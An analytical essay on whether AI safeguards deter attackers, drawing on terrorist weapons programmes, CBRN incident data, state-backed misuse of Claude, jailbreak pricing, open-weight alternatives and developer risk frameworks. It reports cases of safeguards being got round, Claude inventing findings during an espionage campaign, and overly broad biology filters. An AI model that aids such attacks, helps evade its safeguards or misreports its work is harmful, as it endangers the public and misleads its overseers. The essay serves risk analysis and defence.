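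Most of the hackers who defaced Russian and Ukrainian sites weren't ideologues. Fewer than 7 percent of their messages took a side in the war, while 46 percent were jokes, greetings or boasts. One hacker carried out 178 of the 209 defacements of Russian sites on the first day. The two hackers who gave interviews belonged to Kurdish and Brazilian teams with no strong views on Ukraine. The Kurdish hacker said he had carried out many attacks on Turkey and Iran when those countries were attacking Kurds, so hackers who soon lose interest in a foreign war may persist longer in a conflict that involves their own people.

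The war in Gaza provides a slightly better test. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) used the same methods to study the months around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It recorded 1,791 defacements of Israeli sites by 439 hackers. About 31 percent of all the defacements studied in the conflict carried messages supporting Palestine. These hackers were much more openly political than those in the earlier study, but only around five were still active after three weeks. A Telegram channel for pro-Palestinian volunteers, with over 13,000 subscribers, was busy for its first month and then went almost silent.

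Vu and colleagues don't say whether the hackers who wrote political messages lasted longer than the others. Their figures also leave out anyone who switched to a kind of attack they didn't track. Still, if politics made people indifferent to time and effort, more of these hackers should have continued past three weeks, especially since the war was still going on.

Putting these short careers straight into a safety case would be a mistake. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it, so many of the volunteers would not have been counted. Their behaviour helps to explain why few of the many people who are angry about something make a serious attempt, but it is little evidence of how long those who pass the two-week mark would continue.

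### Groups with money and patience

The move from hijacking to kidnapping is the best evidence in these cases that ideology doesn't by itself make attackers disregard added obstacles. But kidnapping was still open to those groups, and we don't know how far they would have gone to hijack planes if they had had no other option. Some attackers need to change their plans only slightly. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) describes the attack on Istanbul's main airport that year. According to Turkish officials, security staff at the entrance turned the attackers away, and they came back with long-range weapons.

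Differences in resources make the hijacking results harder to apply to other groups. Fahey and colleagues found that signs of organisation distinguish terrorist hijackings from others, and they cite earlier research finding that terrorist groups plan better and use more people and weapons. If terrorists did respond less to airport security, they may have cared less about the added difficulty or just been better equipped to overcome it. The hijacking studies can't separate these explanations. They also don't record each group's resources, so we can't learn from them how a rich group would differ from a poor one with the same beliefs.

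An organisation may also weigh costs differently from its members. Dugan and colleagues suggest that a group might care more about publicity or international status than about what happens to the individuals it sends. If a hijacker is arrested, the group could recruit someone else, so longer prison sentences might frighten individual members without making the group much less likely to attack.

Patience is harder still to detect, because hijacking records include the date of each attempt but not how long the hijackers had planned it. Suppose every terrorist group had responded to the 1973 measures by preparing for two years longer, and none had given up. There would have been no terrorist hijackings for two years, and then the old rate would have returned. Averaged through the end of 1985, this would look like a fall of about 15 percent. The average would be the same if 15 percent of the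 groups had given up hijacking immediately and the rest had carried on as before. Both possibilities are well within the interval for terrorist hijackings, but in the first case every group would still have been a threat in 1975.

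## How did groups that wanted mass casualties respond to cost and difficulty?

Hijacking records show when a group attacked but not how long it had prepared. We know far more about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, partly from interviews with former leaders and letters they wrote. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project, and *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints its main findings.

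### Five years of failure

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The cult controlled about two dozen properties, had offices in three other countries and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

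| When | What happened | What Aum did next |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Its first biological attacks harmed nobody | Kept its weapons programmes going |
| Autumn 1990 | Police arrested three leaders over a land fraud | Expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities |
| 1992 | Asahara renewed his interest, apparently on a whim | Started again with a different biological agent |
| 1993 | The new attacks harmed nobody either | Went back to the first agent and failed again |
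| 1994–95 | Its chemical programme had produced sarin | Killed people with it in two years running |

About five years passed between Aum's first biological attacks and its subway attack. A safeguard that added 50 days would have made that period less than 3 percent longer. Aum could also afford to wait, since it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, whereas the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000.

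Members repeatedly exposed themselves by accident to what they had made, but Danzig's team found that this "did not deter pursuit of these weapons". Leaving would have been difficult anyway. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle had taken part in crimes, including murders, and the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed anyone who objected.

The exponential curve we used to work out the effect of a delay assumes that an attacker is as likely to quit on day 1,000 as on day 10. But Aum's leaders probably became less likely to quit over time, because each crime gave them more to lose by stopping. If other groups behave the same way, the people still at work after a year will be harder to discourage than the average person who starts.

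### What did change the cult's plans?

Failure with biological weapons affected Aum's choice of weapon. The cult had worked on chemical weapons at the same time, and Bleek describes them as ultimately a substitute for the biological programme. Asahara decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said when the study came out that biological work requires a practical feel for the laboratory, while people with suitable training find chemical work more familiar.

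So Aum was sensitive to difficulty in one sense, since it moved from a method that kept failing to one that worked. In this case the displacement made things worse, because the new method killed people and the old one had not.

The prospect of arrest affected Aum more than any expense did. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990, they were investigating a land purchase and didn't know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Yet Aum dismantled its facilities and didn't return to biological weapons until 1992. Danzig's team concluded that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work. This suggests that an AI developer's threat to report users might matter to a rich group that the price of a jailbreak wouldn't deter. But Aum resumed when the danger seemed to have passed, so the fear of arrest delayed its work but didn't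 change its goals.

Secrecy also made the work harder. Aum's leaders did the most important work themselves, which kept the programmes hidden but cut them off from people with better skills. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that he told two senior colleagues he had mastered a certain procedure in two weeks. A researcher in a professional laboratory had failed at it for six months and had to go abroad for training. Neither colleague was responsible for the programme or would have known enough to check his claim.

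Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame failures in Aum's nuclear and chemical projects on fantastical thinking, the cult's ideology and capricious leadership. Bleek likewise thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to its biological failures as the difficulty of the work did. A better-run group with the same money might have got further, although groups that want to bring about the end of the world may not often be well run.

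### Al-Qaeda and the appeal of a cheap weapon

Al-Qaeda's leaders left a written explanation of their interest in biological weapons. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One held a message dated 15 April 1999 to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

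Zawahiri had been reading a book about such weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only because "the enemy" kept expressing concern that people could make them "simply with easily available materials". He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, and he recommended hiring a specialist as the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. The two men started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

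This looks like an attacker who responds to what he thinks a weapon will cost, rather than to what it actually costs. Suppose al-Qaeda would have paid $10 million for a working weapon (an invented figure). Ignoring any penalty for failure, a $4,000 project would then be worth starting if it had at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of success. If Zawahiri had believed the work would cost $4 million, he would have needed at least a 40 percent chance. People who underestimate the cost can therefore decide to pursue a weapon when an accurate estimate would have deterred them.

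This is only one message, and George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave a different account. He said that Aum's subway attack had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that Zawahiri may have had in mind a 1997 television interview in which the US defence secretary held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Asahara, after years of failure, took such warnings as a lure, while Zawahiri, who was just starting, took them as useful information. AI developers risk attracting such groups in the same way when they announce that a new model could help people make weapons.

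The project went badly. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe but failed to get what he had gone for. He complained about the shortage of money and asked for more, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, whom Leitenberg considers unqualified for the work. After the American invasion forced him out of his laboratory in Kandahar, Sufaat tried to restart the programme through a scientist in Indonesia, who refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

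Al-Qaeda reacted to its first failure by replacing the man in charge, and we can't tell how many more failures it would have tolerated. We also can't infer much from the small budget of its biological project. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says the group had paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, at least 375 times that budget. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that frustration with the nuclear effort led to the biological one. If so, al-Qaeda, like Aum, moved towards whatever looked easier.

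A developer should take care with the $30,000 limit for the same reason. This project's first budget was well below the limit, so an observer might have classed the people running it as novices. But they could ask a rich organisation for more money if the work looked promising.

Experts disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to having an anthrax weapon. Harmouch writes that Sufaat and the microbiologist obtained strains of anthrax and that only the invasion stopped them. Leitenberg, who studied the declassified documents, says the group never had a strain capable of causing disease, and the Combating Terrorism Center also reports that the microbiologist failed to get one. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies had thought, but that doesn't show that al-Qaeda had a weapon.

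### How many others have tried?

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, counted 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, the total includes attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", and covers only people with an ideological motive. Binder (2025) describes a separate database for criminals who used the same materials, and gives an updated POICN count of 593 events from 1990 to 2024, or about 17 a year. START revised and combined some of its databases between the two counts, so the 76 additional events may not all have happened after 2017.

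Somebody used a weapon in 224 of the 517 events. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the other 57 percent, because police broke up some of the plots and others were hardly more than talk. The count also leaves out the people most clearly deterred by difficulty, those who considered such a weapon, found it too hard and told nobody.

Most of the attacks did little damage. When the database held 565 events, it recorded 965 deaths from chemical agents, 19 from biological agents and none from radiological or nuclear weapons. That is an average of fewer than two deaths per event, and fewer in total than terrorists kill with guns and explosives in a typical year.

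In 2015 Islamic State made a chemical warfare agent, which Leitenberg calls the first such success by a non-state group since Aum's about 22 years earlier. The group had a substantial income and controlled Mosul, where it could work undisturbed. Even so, the product was poor, the quantities were small, and Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it. These advantages got Islamic State further than most groups, but it still didn't produce a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

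The other case is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Leitenberg attributes them to a highly trained researcher at a leading American biodefence laboratory. Such a person already has the skill and equipment that Aum spent years trying to acquire, so an attack would take him little extra effort. A safety case about novices would not cover him. But the letters aren't good evidence of what someone bent on mass murder would do, because the sender may not have wanted to kill thousands.

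### Why do most terrorists keep to guns and bombs?

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. In the brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe most terrorist groups as conservative. These groups are short of money and skilled people. A gun is cheap and nearly always works, while a new weapon that fails wastes those scarce resources and embarrasses the group. Testing a new weapon also increases the chance that the authorities will notice.

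All of that shows sensitivity to cost and risk, like that of criminals who keep using an old exploit because a new one takes too much work. But Byman and Subrahmanian also give a reason for avoiding biological weapons that has nothing to do with cost. Most groups use violence to win political concessions or attention, and they depend on supporters whom a plague might kill too. Even Islamic State had a constituency it wouldn't want to harm. Such a group might turn down a biological weapon even if it were free.

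The two explanations predict different behaviour only once weapons become cheap. In the invented example below, each attacker picks the option with the higher net value. The weapon's expected benefit is 100 to a cult that wants mass death and 10 to a movement that wants to keep its supporters.

| | Cult | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of a conventional attack | 20 | 20 |
| Net value of the weapon when it costs 150 | −50 | −140 |
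| Net value of the weapon when it costs 60 | 40 | −50 |
| Net value of the weapon when it is free | 100 | 10 |

When the weapon costs 150, both groups use guns, and an analyst who looked only at their attacks couldn't tell them apart. At 60, the cult switches to the weapon, but the movement never does at any cost. If nearly all terrorists are like the movement, the long record of attacks with guns and bombs mostly reflects what they want, and we can learn little from it about how the rare cult would respond to cheaper help.

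Real groups provide some evidence for both explanations. Leitenberg expects that neither Hezbollah nor Hamas will pursue these weapons, although both are well organised, militarily strong and in control of territory. If he is right, lack of means can't be the main reason. Al-Qaeda's leaders, by contrast, said they wanted such weapons and paid people to work on them, but their most destructive attack used hijacked aircraft. This suggests that cost and difficulty did hold them back.

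Byman and Subrahmanian see a greater danger in cults and "nihilistic violent extremists", an FBI category for people who hate society in general and want it to collapse. These groups have no supporters to lose. There are presumably few of them, and even fewer with as much money as Aum had, but cost may be the only thing stopping them from causing mass casualties.

### What terrorists do with AI

So far terrorists seem to use AI mainly for things they already did. The CSIS brief predicts the largest effects in propaganda, recruitment and fraud. For attacks, it predicts only a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors." It cites an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 that reportedly accuses a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives before a bombing in Delhi.

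Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes similar cases in *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and trains some of them in person. A study of Boko Haram in Nigeria found that the group used AI to plan attacks and solve problems with its weapons. Brobst worries that AI companies concentrate on the threat of weapons of mass destruction and neglect the conventional attacks that terrorists are much more likely to carry out.

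These cases fit the conservative pattern, because each attacker used a cheap, available tool for a familiar kind of violence. They may even strengthen the pattern. If AI raised the net value of a conventional attack from 20 to 45 in the example above, the cult would stay with guns even if the weapon cost only 60. This wouldn't apply to a cult that saw no value in killing a few dozen people.

Harmouch is more alarmed, arguing that new technology, including AI, has brought work that once needed a state laboratory within reach of "determined actors". She points to recent al-Qaeda publications that call for such weapons, including a 2022 book whose author claimed the raw materials were easy to get. Zawahiri believed the same in 1999, and this turned out to be badly wrong for al-Qaeda. Harmouch also runs a consultancy that sells threat assessments, which is a reason to look for independent support.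 Byman and Subrahmanian accept that the best models now outperform experts at some narrow scientific tasks, but think practical skill, equipment and organisation remain major obstacles.

Aum's history suggests one way AI might help such groups more than these cautious forecasts imply. Its leaders had to choose between keeping the programme secret and bringing in experts. Al-Qaeda also had trouble recruiting experts, because scientists it approached turned out to be unsuitable or refused. An AI assistant would offer advice without the group having to recruit anyone, and it might tell an overconfident amateur that his results were worthless. It couldn't supply practical experience, and a leader as capricious as Asahara might have ignored it. A safeguard that identifies users and reports the dangerous ones would also bring back some of the risk of exposure that comes with recruiting outsiders.

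Safeguards on one company's model can't do this alone, because someone can download another model and run it on his own computer, where he has no account to lose and nobody to report him. On 26 May 2026 the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generating models for download, according to CSIS. Most are presumably small or close copies of one another, so the total is a poor guide to how many would be useful to a terrorist.

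### Has difficulty kept the world safe?

In 2018 Leitenberg reviewed roughly 25 years of predictions by prominent people that a mass-casualty attack would happen, and judged the threat "very low". He thought Aum's and al-Qaeda's biological programmes both failed because they lacked a suitable organism and competent people. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* also takes the cult's failure as a sign that such attacks are harder than many have claimed. On this account, difficulty has protected us, and safeguards are valuable because they stop AI systems from removing it. An AI system that did remove it would be dangerous even if very few people wanted to use it for an attack.

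Danzig's team drew a less comforting lesson from the same cult. They noted that serious failures came before or alongside Aum's successes, and warned that a failed programme may later succeed if its members persist. Bleek agrees, and adds that the lack of consequences for its early attacks emboldened Aum. On this account, the risk depends on the few groups that persist, not on the many that never tried or soon lost interest. Aum, the best documented of the persistent groups, kept going for five years.

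The absence of a catastrophe can't settle the matter. If such attacks happen at a constant average rate, and none happened in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the usual 95 percent level is

−ln(0.05) / 35 ≈ 0.086 a year

or about one every 12 years. The true rate could be far lower. But a record this short is consistent with a danger that most people would find intolerable, and it comes almost entirely from a time before capable AI systems.

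Persistence also helped Aum less than its five years of effort might suggest. Like the hired hackers who kept returning to the same mailbox, the cult kept trying biological weapons, and its attempts seem to have failed for the same underlying reasons each time. Its mass attacks killed people only after it switched weapons. Persistent groups are therefore more worrying if they learn from their failures or find better help, and AI could make both easier.

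A third explanation for the good record is that somebody stopped the attackers. Harmouch credits American intelligence and military pressure for the absence of an al-Qaeda attack with such weapons, and quotes a former acting director of the CIA who largely agrees, though he has an obvious interest in that view. Still, an invasion did end the Kandahar laboratory, and arrests interrupted Aum.

If this is right, a delay can help even against people who will never give up, because it gives others more time to find them. The earlier formula still applies, with τ as the average time until someone stops the project. Suppose a group never gives up but faces a constant risk of discovery, and lasts two and a half years on average, about as long as al-Qaeda's programme did. A safeguard that adds 50 days to the project reduces the group's chance of finishing by 1 − exp(−50/913), or about 5 percent, and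 one that adds a year reduces it by 33 percent.

That benefit depends on someone investigating. In 1993 Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack.

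## Do safeguards matter to states and other well-resourced actors?

Aum's leaders dismantled their weapons facilities because they feared the Japanese police. A government that wants such weapons has no police to fear at home, and it already employs scientists and hackers. People who discuss AI safeguards often leave governments, and other groups with money and trained staff, out of their analysis. Some argue that these actors will do whatever it takes to evade safeguards, so safeguards are irrelevant to them. Others argue that these actors already know how to do the work, so AI adds little and a safety argument doesn't need to cover them.

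Both claims seem to imply that a developer can ignore states, but for very different reasons. If the price claim is true, safeguards fail against a state every time, which is acceptable only if the state gains almost nothing by getting past them.

### Which claim does a safety argument need?

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the uplift, R(post) − R(none), has to stay below a threshold. If a state pays whatever evasion costs and loses no time over it, the safeguarded assistant is as dangerous as an unprotected one, so R(post) equals R(pre) and

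U = R(pre) − R(none)

The formula no longer includes the safeguards, so the uplift can be small only if an unprotected assistant adds little to what the state could already do. This is the expertise claim, which the price claim does not support. Claim C1, which excludes such actors from the published safety case, also depends on the expertise claim.

Even a little help from AI can matter when an attacker can do enormous damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state starts one weapons project every five years, a success would kill 100,000 people, and AI raises the chance of success from 4 to 5 percent. AI would then add 0.2 × 100,000 × 0.01 = 200 expected deaths a year, four times the threshold of 50 in the earlier example. To stay within that threshold, AI could raise the chance of success by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

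The two claims also fit together badly. Ignoring the risk of punishment, the most a group should pay to get past safeguards is

(p_with − p_without) × benefit + effort saved

where p_with and p_without are its chances of success with and without the AI's help. If AI adds almost nothing, this sum is usually close to zero, and the group should give up after a refusal or two. So when a state goes to great trouble to use a protected model, that is some evidence against the expertise claim. It isn't conclusive, because the state may value success so highly that a tiny improvement is worth a lot, or may find evasion cheap.

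### How much does AI help experts?

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

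The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language model expert to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

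Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to show that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. If each specialist team were twice as likely as each generalist team to take first place, and then second, generalists would still take both places one time in 12. So the result favours "no difference" over an advantage of that size by only about 2.4 to 1. Every team also used AI, so we don't know whether the specialists would have won without it.

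Even a large time saving may not matter much to a patient group. The group described in the previous section, for example, never gives up and lasts two and a half years on average before someone stops it. Saving 70 days makes it about 8 percent more likely to finish. The greater danger is that AI gives the group knowledge it could not have obtained otherwise.

Other tests support the same conclusion as the exercise. Chemists who tested the model found that it did better work for users with more expertise, which counts against the claim that specialists have little to learn from it. In a separate trial, seven chemists with access to the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet, though three people is a very small control group. Several experts reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

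The same tests found serious weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In an exercise in which five teams planned a biological catastrophe, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory. Expert teams are better able than novices to catch such mistakes, so these weaknesses may protect us least against the most skilled groups.

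### What have state-backed groups done with it?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude models to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

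Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. People who do only 10 to 20 percent of the work could run five to ten times as many operations, provided their time was the limiting factor. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

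None of this shows that the group broke into a network it could not have entered without AI. It relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and Anthropic gives no success rate for similar campaigns by human hackers. AI may have helped mainly by increasing the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed in their model. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or publish technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution and the percentages.

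Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes more cases. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI to detect when security products began to recognise its malware, and then to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Defenders used to slow such groups down by forcing them to make new tools. Anthropic argues that AI has, at least in theory, shifted this burden onto the defenders.

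A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had missile hardware but seems to have been short of programmers, so it fits Saxe's guess that armed groups and weaker states might gain more from AI than the best state hacking programmes do.

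Anthropic can see only the groups that use its products. A state for which AI is useless would never appear in these reports, so we can't use them to estimate how many states benefit. But a developer can justify ignoring all well-resourced actors only if AI adds little for every one that might attempt a catastrophe. Mythos 5 already casts doubt on that assumption. The espionage cases are weaker evidence against it, because helping a state steal emails doesn't show that AI would help it kill people.

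### Will they pay any price?

Some groups have returned quickly after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Its customers included virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, and one of them was seeking a grant for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and of quickly switching to another pool of accounts when Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000.

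But these users responded differently to refusals than to bans. The platform's operator built a system that routed requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. An actor willing to make any effort to get Claude's help would have kept trying to get it, but this operator looked for something easier, as Aum did when its biological weapons kept failing.

A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the newer models blocked that kind of work, so all of these conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. The safeguards didn't stop the project, but Anthropic judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help with analysis and study design, and far less than a stronger model could have given.

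Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and a scientist who wants help with a grant application is presumably less determined than a secret weapons programme. The cases therefore show only that some state-supported users avoid costs. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or the Mythos models during the period. That may be because the safeguards worked, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

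The price claim also assumes that someone has already found a jailbreak that money can buy. If no one has, the buyer has to pay for research that may fail. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. A state that had one would keep it secret, though, so we can infer less from this about states than about hobbyists who like to publish what they find.

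### What else could they use?

Someone who can't get help from the best-protected model has several alternatives. The easiest is to use another company's model with weaker safeguards, as the platform's operator did with refused requests. A group can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, because the developer has published the numerical weights that make it work. A state might even steal the weights of a closed model.

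Open-weight models are less useful the further they lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. On AISI's longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from November 2025.

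| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and covers a newer model, GLM-5.3. These numbers may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but considers it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even a lag of a few months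 can mean a large difference in ability, because in April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has ever recorded.

None of these estimates measures help with biological weapons. If a lag of four to eight months applied to that help too, an open model as capable as Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, and a group could get the same help by waiting. For the group that lasts two and a half years on average, waiting four months would reduce the chance of finishing by about 12 percent, and waiting eight months would reduce it by about 23 percent. Waiting would only delay a state that nobody is likely to stop.

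The lag depends partly on closed models, because developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this without permission, including Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. It says that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern dangerous subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. It also says that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but aimed its main effort at another American company's model. Anthropic is complaining about its competitors, so independent confirmation would be useful. Safeguards like Fable's could lengthen the lag if they slow distillation, but one company can't lengthen it alone while its competitors' models are easier to copy.

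Theft is the hardest of these routes, but Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

### Why the cheapest alternative sets a limit

A group that wants a certain kind of help will choose the cheapest way of getting it. The cost that a developer's safeguards impose is therefore

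cost imposed = min(E, S)

where E is the evasion cost and S is the cost of the cheapest adequate alternative. S has to include any extra work that a weaker model leaves for the group to do. In this invented example, a group wants help from Company A's model, which is the best available.

| Route | Cost of access | Extra work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past Company A's safeguards | $200,000 | none | $200,000 |
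| Get past a competitor's safeguards | $1,000 | $49,000 | $50,000 |
| Run an open-weight model | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Steal Company A's weights | $5,000,000 | none | $5,000,000 |

The group uses the competitor's model and pays $50,000. If Company A spends heavily to raise the cost of evading its safeguards to $2 million, the group still pays $50,000. If the competitor then improves its own safeguards until its route costs $150,000, the group runs the open-weight model for $80,000. As long as that model is good enough, the two companies can't raise the group's cost above $80,000.

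Suppose that only Company A's model is adequate for one crucial step. The group then can't use the competitor's model or the open-weight model for that step, so it has to pay $200,000 to evade Company A's safeguards. If Company A raises its evasion cost again, the group has to pay the increase, up to the $5 million that theft would cost. Safeguards can therefore achieve the most on a model while it can do something that no other model can.

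The limit also gives a developer a tempting new version of the expertise claim, that AI helps states but the developer's own model adds little because R(none) includes competitors' models. Suppose a state's chance of success is 4 percent without AI and 6 percent with help from either of two equally good models. Each company can correctly calculate that its own model's uplift is zero, because withdrawing it would change nothing. Neither company's safety case would then include the two percentage points that the models add together. A government or an industry body could add up the risk across companies, but a single developer's safety case isn't designed to do that.

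### Which actors do the frameworks cover?

Developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. The table compares what each covers in biology.

| Level | Who gets the help | What it lets them do |
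|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain known weapons and use them |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Create known threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and use new weapons without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |

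OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could carry out the whole process without human help. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines the levels by what a model can do to well-defended systems, not by who is using it.

Both companies consider novices who want known weapons and experts who want new ones. This leaves out a skilled team that wants a known weapon and would get it sooner or more reliably with AI. Protections meant for novices may also stop such a team, but tests of how long a novice takes to evade them have not shown this.

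Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist. A model can greatly speed up a team that already has its specialists without meeting that threshold, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 does roughly this. The company therefore added new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5, despite judging the model to be below the threshold. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that trigger them "sometimes comically" broad, so the filters also affect ordinary users.

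*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, covers a wider range of attackers. It sorts them into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. The lowest class is an amateur with about $1,000 and a few days. Criminal gangs and insiders are in the middle, and the highest class is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with up to about 1,000 skilled people, several years and $1 billion. But the report covers people who steal a model, not those who misuse it through an ordinary account. A developer that follows one scheme for theft and another for misuse could therefore plan for a state stealing its model but only for a novice misusing it through an account.

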